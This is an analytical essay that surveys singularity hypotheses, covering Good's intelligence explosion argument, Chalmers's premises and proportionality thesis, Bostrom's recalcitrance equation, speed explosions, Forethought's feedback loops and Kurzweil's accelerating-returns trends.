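# Singularity hypotheses: what each claims, what each assumes, and whether any is useful

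## What a singularity hypothesis claims

A singularity hypothesis is a claim that some quantity, such as machine intelligence, technology or economic output, will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a break in human history. The best-known version is about artificial intelligence (AI). In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Other versions are about the whole economy, human enhancement, or technical change in general. People may use "the singularity" to mean any of these, and they disagree about whether it would take hours or decades and whether anyone could foresee what comes after it.

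### The word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, often because it grows without limit nearby, as 1/x does near x = 0. In physics, a familiar example is the centre of a black hole, where general relativity gives an infinite density. Physicists do not expect the theory to be accurate there and suspect that a quantum theory is needed. An event horizon surrounds the centre, and no light or other signal can cross it outwards. Writers on technology have borrowed the ideas of infinity, a theory that fails and a horizon, often without saying which they meant.

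The term "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam 1958), a memoir of the Hungarian-American mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation between the two friends about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their known form. He did not say which of them chose the word or what would cause the break. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden 2016), a report for the London thinktank Sapience Project, nevertheless treats the remark as von Neumann's forecast and as the canonical definition, although one sentence of reminiscence is weak support for either.

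Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present use. The earliest quotation in SF Dictionary's entry *Singularity* comes from his January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine, where he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and compared the transition to the space-time at the centre of a black hole. His essay for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), spread the idea much further. In it he called the event "a point where our models must be discarded" and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He read von Neumann as thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas he himself thought the cause had to be a superhuman mind.

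In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that his use of "singularity" takes from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity fails, though nothing need become infinite there, and from physics the idea of a place where the rules change and prediction gets harder. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of safety research on AI with human-like breadth, uses the word in the same loose way, for the point at which existing models break down.

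Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the term with his best-seller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defines the singularity, in a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life cannot return to what it was. This period results from the general pace of change, whereas Vinge had described an event with one specific cause, the superhuman mind. Later users moved further from Vinge's meaning. A *New Yorker* writer in 2011, quoted in SF Dictionary, credited the term to Kurzweil and applied it to the moment when machines match human intelligence. Kurzweil himself expects machines to reach that level in 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045.

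### Three parts

Eden recalled that by 2009 it was still unclear which arguments the critics of the singularity were attacking. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012), the introduction to a volume of essays by defenders and critics, proposed a common form for the rival accounts. It defines a singularity hypothesis as having three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the accelerating growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

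*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues against a version in which the accelerating quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. In this version, it accelerates because the agents improve themselves, and after the discontinuity the human future depends largely on machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Changing any one part produces a different hypothesis, with different evidence for and against it. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, has used economic output in place of intelligence, which makes national accounts the relevant data and removes the need to define intelligence. Thorstad does not attack such economic claims. He calls them weaker and highly contentious, but thinks they merit serious consideration, and he points to the economist William Nordhaus for a discussion. Others have measured acceleration in computations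 per dollar, or in the intervals between great events. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, in an abstract on the website of *Singularity Hypotheses*, observed that the intervals between the most notable events of the last 40,000 years seem to shrink towards zero within the next few decades. He then asked whether the pattern is only a by-product of how people divide their memory between the recent and the distant past, so acceleration measured this way may be an artefact.

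The third part varies just as much. Eden distinguishes a singularity of artificial minds, often presented as a danger to humanity, from a singularity of enhanced humans, usually presented as a release from disease and ageing. The physicist Eric Chaisson leaves out the discontinuity. He accepts the acceleration and expects superintelligence, but sees no reason to rank it above earlier steps in the growth of complexity, from galaxies to living things. His theory of acceleration therefore doesn't meet the three-part definition of a singularity hypothesis.

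In 2016 Eden listed superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, as a separate component of the definition, and explained in a footnote that the 2012 version had taken it as implied. An economy that grew explosively because robots of ordinary ability became very cheap would meet the 2012 definition but not the 2016 one. The 2012 definition is better for sorting the claims because it leaves open whether a break in history requires a superhuman mind.

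Neither definition includes a cause. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion that AI could drive by improving software alone, one that would also need AI to improve chip technology, and one that would need AI to improve chip production as well. The quantity is the same in all three, but the explosions would run at different speeds, because training a new model takes far less time than building a new chip factory. Different shortages could also stop them.

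### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had earlier sorted the field by its arguments. In a post on the institute's blog, he distinguished three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The accelerating change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, observes that technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which can be used to date future developments fairly precisely. Vinge's event horizon school claims that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because one would need to be as smart as those minds to know what they would do.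 The intelligence explosion school, which Yudkowsky traced to Good and supported himself, claims that intelligence produces technology, which can in turn raise intelligence, creating a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and produces superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

Yudkowsky reasonably thought that the core claims support one another, but none of them implies another. Technology could keep accelerating for centuries without an intelligence explosion, with human engineers at every step. A superhuman mind that never improved itself might still make decisions that were impossible to foresee. An explosion could begin after decades of stagnation, because the self-improvement loop requires a sufficiently able machine but no earlier trend. Even a sharp break does not require acceleration. *An overview of models of technological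 singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) includes a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly from far below. People are poor at distinguishing between low levels of intelligence, so the machines seem to stand still and then leap past humans.

The strong claims contradict one another. Extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 requires assuming that superhuman minds, once they exist, will neither speed up progress nor make it unpredictable. Evidence for one school therefore does not carry over to the next, and a century of steady growth in computing power does little to show whether machines could redesign themselves.

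### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Suppose a quantity A equals 1 at time 0 and is initially rising at a speed of 1 per unit of time. If the speed never changes, growth is linear and A = 1 + t. If the speed always equals A, so that dA/dt = A, growth is exponential, and A rises at a constant percentage rate, doubling every 0.69 units of time. If the speed always equals the square of A, so that dA/dt = A², growth is hyperbolic and A = 1/(1 − t).

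| Time | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

On the hyperbolic curve, A reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A takes 0.5 units of time to go from 1 to 2, then 0.25 to reach 4, then 0.125 to reach 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time.

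Both curves belong to one family, dA/dt = Aʳ. The exponent r, called the returns parameter, measures how strongly the current level of A drives further growth. When r is below 1, A keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called a finite-time singularity, and the growth is called singular. If A starts at 1, that date is 1/(r − 1), so r = 2 gives time 1 and r = 1.1 gives time 10. A small difference in r can therefore determine whether growth is exponential or singular, and much of the later dispute is about the value of r.

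Growth can also be faster than any exponential and still stay finite. It is super-exponential whenever the percentage rate keeps rising. If that rate rises exponentially, as in one part of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, A becomes enormous but is finite at every date.

"Accelerating" is ambiguous for the same reason. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since each year adds more than the last, but its percentage rate is constant. Thorstad points out that it can be slow, since a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hyperbolic model of 2014, by contrast, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the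 singularity was already under way, and described it as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That may describe fast progress accurately, but it is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's, and it leaves out the tipping point that most earlier authors meant by "singularity".

Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among the meanings of "singularity" but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. He cites the physicist Didier Sornette and a co-author for the usual reading, which is that the infinity is an idealisation marking a coming change of regime, when forces missing from the model take over. Some growth economists go further and reject any equation for the growth of knowledge that reaches infinity at a finite future date (every r above 1) or starts from zero at a finite past date (every r below 1). That leaves only exponential growth (r = 1). Sandberg objects,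 reasonably, that a model can fit the present and the near future well without holding for ever.

The weakness of that defence is that a model may fail long before it reaches infinity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Population growth left the hyperbola in the 1970s, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites flattens out at around 11 billion by 2100. In the table above, A reaches only 2 if a limit stops growth at time 0.5, but 100 if the limit comes at 0.99. The equation is the same in both cases and does not determine where the limit lies. Someone who predicts a discontinuity has to argue separately that growth will last long enough to cause one.

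### The varieties

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use by 2009, many of them overlapping. Besides the ideas of Yudkowsky's three schools, they include a "metasystem transition", the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin's term for separate systems joining under a higher level of control, as when single cells became animals. Francis Heylighen expects such a transition to produce a global superorganism of people and machines. Another meaning, represented by Sornette and the physicist Geoffrey West, is that growing interconnection brings greater benefits and more instability until a crisis forces a change. The collection edited by Eden and colleagues, earlier titled *The Singularity Hypothesis*, adds essays by David Pearce on biological enhancement and by Randal Koene on whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain in enough detail to behave like it.

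| Variety | Quantity | Mechanism | Discontinuity | Main authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Machine intelligence | Each generation of machines designs a better one | Machines far beyond human ability decide what happens | Good, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the philosopher David Chalmers |
| Accelerating change | Technological capability, for example computations per dollar | Better tools speed up the making of the next tools | Change so fast that it transforms human life for good | Kurzweil |
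| Event horizon | Intelligence of the most capable minds | Any route to minds smarter than human ones | Existing models of the future stop working | Vinge |
| Economic singularity | Output of goods and services | Machines replace scarce labour, or a larger economy yields more ideas | Growth far outside the historical range | Hanson; Nordhaus as examiner |
| Posthuman singularity | Human intelligence | Biological enhancement, links between brain and computer, whole-brain emulation | Posthumans succeed present-day humans | Kurzweil, Pearce, Koene |
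| Metasystem transition | Degree of global coordination | People and machines merge into a system with common control | A global superorganism | Turchin, Heylighen |
| Complexity crisis | Size and interconnection of society | Interconnection raises payoffs and instability together | A crisis, then different dynamics | Sornette, West |

The event horizon and the metasystem transition fit the three-part definition loosely. Each involves a discontinuity, but a single superhuman mind would be enough to cause the first, and a single merger the second, without any acceleration beforehand.

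### Four tests of usefulness

A definition alone does not show that a hypothesis is worth having. Yudkowsky complained that many accounts of the singularity lack separate premises and conclusions. His example was an old definition of the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. Nothing follows from that definition. At a conference in Munich, Eden (2010) similarly asked what exactly the claim is, what is accelerating and by which metric, and whether and how evidence could refute or corroborate it.

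Four tests of a singularity hypothesis's usefulness follow from these complaints. First, it defines a quantity that different people could measure with roughly the same result. Second, it states a mechanism, so that someone can check each link instead of extending a curve. Third, observations could count against it, preferably before the predicted break, because later evidence can't help anyone prepare. Fourth, a government, company or researcher who believed it would have reason to act differently from one who did not.

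A hypothesis can be useful in this sense whether or not it is true. Von Foerster's forecast was wrong, but it predicted a quantity that censuses count and gave a date that anyone could check.

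## The intelligence explosion

Of all the varieties, the intelligence explosion has the most carefully stated argument.

### Good's argument

Good, a statistician on Alan Turing's codebreaking team during the Second World War, had the idea by 1959. In a report that year, he wrote that people could use a good enough machine, costing perhaps 100 million dollars, to design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would then clearly occur. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, published by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, quotes the report.

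Six years later, Good published the version that later authors quote. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because such a machine could design its own successors, Good called the first one "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

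Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine does it better than any person.
3. A machine that designs better than people can design a machine better than itself.
4. Each new machine can do the same in turn.
5. The machines do in fact design their successors, and fast enough for the result to count as an explosion.

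Good thought that building the first machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and he spent most of the paper on a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings. He said much less about what would happen once the machine was built. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the technology think tank IEET, observes that his idea was more about how an explosion begins than how far or fast it goes.

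If the first machine can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design, it can also design one more intelligent than itself. This is because people designed the first machine, so it can't be more intelligent than the best machine they can design. It is harder to establish whether every later machine can also design one more intelligent than itself.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to name the step they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The argument is:

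1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers deliberately chose long time spans, defining "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He considered "within years" a reasonable reading of the two later steps, but the looser wording is easier to defend. It also makes his conclusion weaker than Good's, since a superintelligence that arrived sixty years after human-level AI would satisfy it.

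A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People or machines may not want to build a successor, or someone may prevent them. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, most thought the government would not try it, because a foreign power might then build such systems first.

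Chalmers concedes in a footnote that a lack of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the system never had the ability. If every shortage of chips or electricity counts as a defeater, the conclusion could be true even if no explosion ever happened.

### From people to AI+

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by appealing to whole-brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a system whose parts interact according to laws. He expects that people will eventually be able to simulate such a system closely, and that a close enough simulation will behave as intelligently as the original. John Searle and other philosophers object that a simulated brain might have no understanding. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. This measure is enough here because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform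 the world whether or not it had a mind.

His second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a flaw in this inference. Even if intelligence evolves on almost no planets, every observer lives on a planet where it did, so human existence is poor evidence that the process is easy. The separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses partly answers this objection, but Chalmers still gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role in 2012.

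This leaves emulation as the main support for human-level AI, which is a poor starting point for the extension premise. Chalmers supports that premise with the idea of an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably qualify. Emulation may not, since a more accurate simulation of a brain is only more like that brain. Chalmers replies that emulated researchers, running fast or in large groups, would help to find an extendible method, which is plausible but adds a step to the argument. The gap matters less now that the most capable systems come from machine learning, which engineers have already extended many times.

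An opponent could still claim that human intelligence is at or near a maximum, or that people can build machines up to their own level but no further. Chalmers cannot rule out either claim, but he rightly thinks it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached the maximum.

### The induction and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers argues by induction for the amplification premise, which contains Good's loop. Suppose the first AI+ is, say, 1.1 times as intelligent as its creator. If every such machine can build a successor 1.1 times as intelligent as itself, the series will eventually pass any finite level of intelligence. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, the series reaches it in 49 generations.

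The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's premise that each machine can design a better one does not guarantee an explosion by itself. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the gains are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time. Every machine is still more intelligent than its creator and the series never ends, but the total gain stays below 22 per cent.

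Early gains can't make up for a later failure. If twelve generations each gain 10 per cent and the next gains nothing, the series stops at about three times human intelligence. The thesis therefore has to hold at every step up to superintelligence, though not beyond it. Chalmers accordingly limits it to one type of machine and a finite number of generations, such as 100.

He gives two reasons to believe it. A 10 per cent gain in intellectual ability would probably lead to many breakthroughs, so the next gain might well be larger than 10 per cent. Small differences in design ability among people also seem to produce large differences in results: Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This comparison is weak evidence. Turing also differed from an average person in training, colleagues and opportunity, and we can't infer from two people of the same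 era how later generations of designers would fare after earlier ones had made the easier improvements. Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers focuses on this lack of support.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He adds that even a limited rise in intelligence, combined with a large rise in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion.

### The argument without general intelligence

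Some psychologists and philosophers deny that intelligence is a single thing, or that one scale could measure both people and machines. Chalmers therefore restates the argument with two narrower abilities, G and H.

G is a self-amplifying ability, meaning that people can create a system with more of it than they have, and that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. His example is programming ability. H is an ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Its connection to G can be loose, as long as any level of H is within reach of a system with enough G. If both conditions hold, G will explode and H will rise with it, absent defeaters.

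Let G′(x) be the highest value of G that system x can give to a system it creates. The self-amplifying condition is that G′(a)/G′(b) is at least G(a)/G(b) whenever a has more G than b. If people can create a system with δ times their own G, where δ is above 1, that system can create one with at least δ times its own G, and so on. A hundredfold increase takes log 100 / log δ generations, which rounds up to the 49 generations for δ = 1.1.

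The restatement shows that the argument also assumes other abilities will rise with programming ability. Without this, an explosion of programming ability would not matter. Chalmers considers the assumption more plausible for science than for happiness. Even if a trait does not rise with programming ability, machines with great design ability might be able to create other systems that have it. A system well below human level overall could also start the series if it were able to improve itself, although Chalmers knew of no clear example.

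Chalmers's argument doesn't require general intelligence, but it still requires a way to measure G. Its condition compares ratios of G, so G needs a scale on which "1.1 times as much" means something. Chalmers admits that an argument that works on one scale will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, and asks for a scale that fits people's intuitions.

### Objections and replies

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the paper. In *Introduction*, the collection's editor, Awret (2012), matches many of them to the premises they attack. Several critics rejected the emulation argument. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield did so because she thinks the brain is not a computer, and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen because he thinks it is inseparable from its surroundings. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered that engineers could put an AI in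 a robot body or simulate its surroundings too, and that he had allowed centuries for the work.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that the argument proves both too much and too little. He argued that its reasoning, if right, would imply by induction that the singularity already exists. As Chalmers reports it, the objection rests on Bostrom's simulation argument. Superintelligent beings would run so many simulated worlds that most minds, probably including ours, would live in one. Our simulators would then probably destroy us before we built a superintelligence that threatened them.

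Chalmers replied that simulators would probably run millions of worlds at once and only gather statistics at the end. Unwatched worlds would pose little danger to them, so they would have little reason to intervene. He added that destruction counts as a defeater, and he had claimed only that a singularity will happen absent defeaters. That is a fair answer, since Prinz's scenario leaves the induction intact, but it also shows how much the phrase "absent defeaters" excludes.

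The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that the induction fails because ever smaller increases can approach a limit, so an endless series of better machines need not reach superintelligence. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because each machine in the series exceeds its creator by at least a fixed amount. That makes the induction valid, but McDermott's objection then applies to the proportionality thesis, the claim that such machines will always be possible.

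McDermott also doubted that anyone could extend a single method without limit. Chalmers agreed, but said he needed only a small extension, from AI to AI+, after which the more intelligent machines would invent new methods. He added that speed and numbers alone might be nearly enough, since a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond any person.

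Robin Hanson made the opposite complaint, that the conclusion is too weak to matter. He argued that average intelligence test scores have risen by about three points a decade, and culture also develops, so ordinary growth would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but is far less than the gap between a mouse and a person.

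The most instructive objection came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher would be one who surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the human brain limits what teaching can do. The case for an intelligence explosion therefore needs evidence that machine design avoids these two problems, not just an argument of this form.

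Awret reports that the engineer Igor Aleksander raised the issue of diminishing returns in design ability. Chalmers nevertheless regretted that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, and said that the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) replaces the series of generations with a continuous process:

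rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the machine. This effort comes from people at first and increasingly from the machine itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve, so a given effort achieves little when recalcitrance is high.

The equation predicts how intelligence will grow only when combined with an assumption about how recalcitrance changes. If the machine supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, then constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, recalcitrance that falls in inverse proportion to intelligence gives hyperbolic growth, and recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence gives linear growth.

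Bostrom's example, with its doubling in 7.5 months and infinity at 18, follows from a simple set of assumptions. People working alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months, and they keep up the same effort throughout. At time 0 the machine begins to contribute as much as they do, and its contribution then grows in proportion to its intelligence. With intelligence I equal to 1 at time 0, and time in months, this gives

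dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × I × (1 + I)

In the bracket, 1 is the human effort and I is the machine's. The I outside the bracket represents falling recalcitrance. Reaching a given level of I takes 18 × log₂(2I / (1 + I)) months, which is 7.5 for I = 2 and just under 18 for I = 1,000. I becomes infinite at 18 months, the time people alone would take to double it.

Most of this result comes from falling recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stayed at its initial level, the machine would be only three times as intelligent after 18 months, even though it would still contribute to its own design. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, the machine would be about 2.1 times as intelligent.

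Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance could be low around the human level. A design might be complete except for one insight, and finding it would produce a large gain at once. Computing power might be plentiful by then, so the owners could multiply the machine's resources by buying more. A machine that had learned to read could absorb much of what humanity has written. The distance between a dull person and a genius also looks large to people but may be small on a scale of all possible minds, so a machine might cross it quickly.

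These are reasons to expect a jump at one stage, but Thorstad objects that they do not support sustained growth afterwards. Some of the gains have also come earlier than Bostrom imagined. Developers now train language models on a large part of the public internet, so the models absorb much of what humanity has written before they can do any serious design work.

### Speed explosions

A machine can become faster without becoming more intelligent, as when the same program runs on a faster chip. In a speed explosion, faster machines design still faster machines in ever shorter times. Chalmers credits this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who assumed in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that the cost of computing was halving every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the work would go twice as fast and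 the cost would halve every two years.

He put this into two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both equal to 1 at the start:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. At R = 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. A is ln 2 / 4, so x doubles every four years while c stays at 1. The artificial researchers bought with this money make later ones cheaper. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff calculates that this takes about 4.6 years if R = 1, 11 years if R = 0.1 and 21.5 years if R = 0.01.

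Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would fail, most likely because computing could not keep getting cheaper exponentially. But he thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years, and he compared the effect to receiving a century of inventions, from relativity to the digital computer, in a single year. His equations describe growth in the number of researchers and don't require any machine to be cleverer than a human computer scientist, so they don't depend on the proportionality thesis.

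Yudkowsky gave a simpler example in 1996, which Chalmers quotes. In it, computing speed doubles after every two years of work, measured in time as the researchers experience it. When machines do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. As on the hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so all of them happen within four years.

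Chalmers combined the two kinds of explosion by supposing that each generation is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten generations, about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, the machines are 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. Nearly all the gain in intelligence comes in the final moments, at speeds that no physical machine could reach. However, the conclusion still holds if speed is limited. If the machines got no faster after the tenth generation, each later generation would take about 17 hours, and a hundredfold gain in intelligence, which takes 49 generations, would come less than a month after the four years were up. At human speed, those 49 generations would take 98 years.

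An intelligence explosion may need a speed explosion to be sudden. In his series, Yudkowsky assumes that the whole design cycle shortens as the machines think faster. But faster thinking does not remove the time it takes to complete a training run or build a chip factory.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought's researchers Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill included these delays in their 2025 account. Three feedback loops drive the explosions they distinguish. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the methods for getting more out of a trained model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the work of researchers at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, designing better chips that let developers train and run more capable AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and make more chips.

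| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone makes progress accelerate | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and printing new chips: many months | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | About 80% | About 10⁵ times, with energy captured on Earth |

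The last column is in effective compute, the amount of computing that would have the same effect as a given improvement. A thousandfold increase has recently corresponded to about one advance like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The software loop could therefore add about four such advances before it reached physical limits, chip technology another two, and chip production nearly two more. Forethought describes all these numbers as very rough, and the probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

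The software loop will probably start first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can observe their own employees doing it. Research on chip technology depends more on specialists who pass on their skills in person, and chip production needs advanced robots. Later loops would add to earlier ones. Davidson and his colleagues put the chance of accelerating progress at about 75 per cent with software and chip technology, and about 90 per cent with chip production as well.

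Even if software alone ran into diminishing returns, better or more numerous chips could restart an explosion, though it might then be gradual. In one scenario that the three researchers consider fairly plausible, only the full set of loops is strong enough to cause an explosion, and progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 before speeding up. In another, a rapid software explosion stops after a thousandfold gain, and the slower loops drive further progress later. The researchers consider a leap from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because computing power is limited and each model takes time to train.

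They also replace the proportionality thesis with a question that data can help answer: whether doubling research effort more than doubles output. If it does, progress accelerates. They base the 50 per cent figure for software on past returns to research effort. This is better evidence than a comparison between Turing and an average person, but those returns come from work done mostly by people.

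### What the hypothesis assumes

1. People can build a machine that designs AI better than they do. If human ability is near the maximum, the loop never starts.
2. Gains in ability bring gains in design ability that do not shrink too quickly. If they do, each machine improves on the last but the series levels off.
3. The limits lie far above the human level. If they are close, there is a burst of progress and then a plateau.
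4. Nothing else that the work requires, such as chips, energy or experiments, holds it back. If something does, growth follows the supply of that input.
5. Each round of improvement is short. If rounds take years, superintelligence may still come, but over decades.
6. Design ability goes together with the abilities that affect human history. If it doesn't, the result is machines that are superb at designing machines and ordinary at everything else.
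7. People and machines choose to continue, and nobody stops them. If they do not, the ability to cause an explosion exists but goes unused.

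## Accelerating change and long-run trends

Some writers argue from historical records rather than from what a sufficiently able machine could do, as Good, Chalmers and Bostrom did. They take long-run measurements or estimates of a quantity, show that its growth has sped up, and extend the curve until it passes some human threshold or becomes infinite. This method assumes that the curve will keep its shape. It doesn't assume that machines will improve themselves, so the proportionality thesis could be false without affecting it.

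### Kurzweil's law

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil describes two feedback loops. In the first, each stage of biological evolution or technology produces methods that help create the next, so progress speeds up. In the second, success attracts money and people, so the rate of exponential growth itself increases. On his timeline, the first cells took billions of years to evolve, early tools took tens of thousands of years, and by 2001 a fundamental change in technology took only a few years.

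His main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each, he calculated how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The points curve upwards even though the vertical axis is logarithmic, on which steady exponential growth would be a straight line. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

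Moore's law covers only the last part of this graph. Kurzweil divides the machines into five "paradigms": mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each improved until it was nearly exhausted, and then another took over. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and a sixth technology to continue the trend. In his 2005 book, he explains these handovers by arguing that a technology near its limits creates pressure to research a replacement. That pressure doesn't explain why researchers should find one in time.

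The trend has held up well. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, which discusses his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, reports a 20-quadrillion-fold improvement over 80 years, or about one doubling every 18 months. An 80-year average can't show whether the doubling time has kept shrinking since 2001, as Kurzweil's forecasts require.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil also predicts that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. If the rate doubles every ten years, the total is nearly 15,000 years, and he expects faster doublings. The arithmetic is therefore reasonable, but nobody knows how to measure a "year of progress". The graph is much better evidence than the 20,000-year estimate because two people can look up a computer's speed and price and get the same answer.

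### The dates 2029 and 2045

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil fits a formula to the graph. It predicts that 1,000 dollars will buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2023 and that of ten billion brains in about 2049. He estimates one brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and says simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹. The curve is so steep that using the higher figure would delay the first date by less than nine years. The forecasts are therefore much less sensitive to errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power than to changes in the curve.

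Kurzweil's better-known dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. In a passage quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he describes 2045 as the year by which people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billion times by merging with machines.

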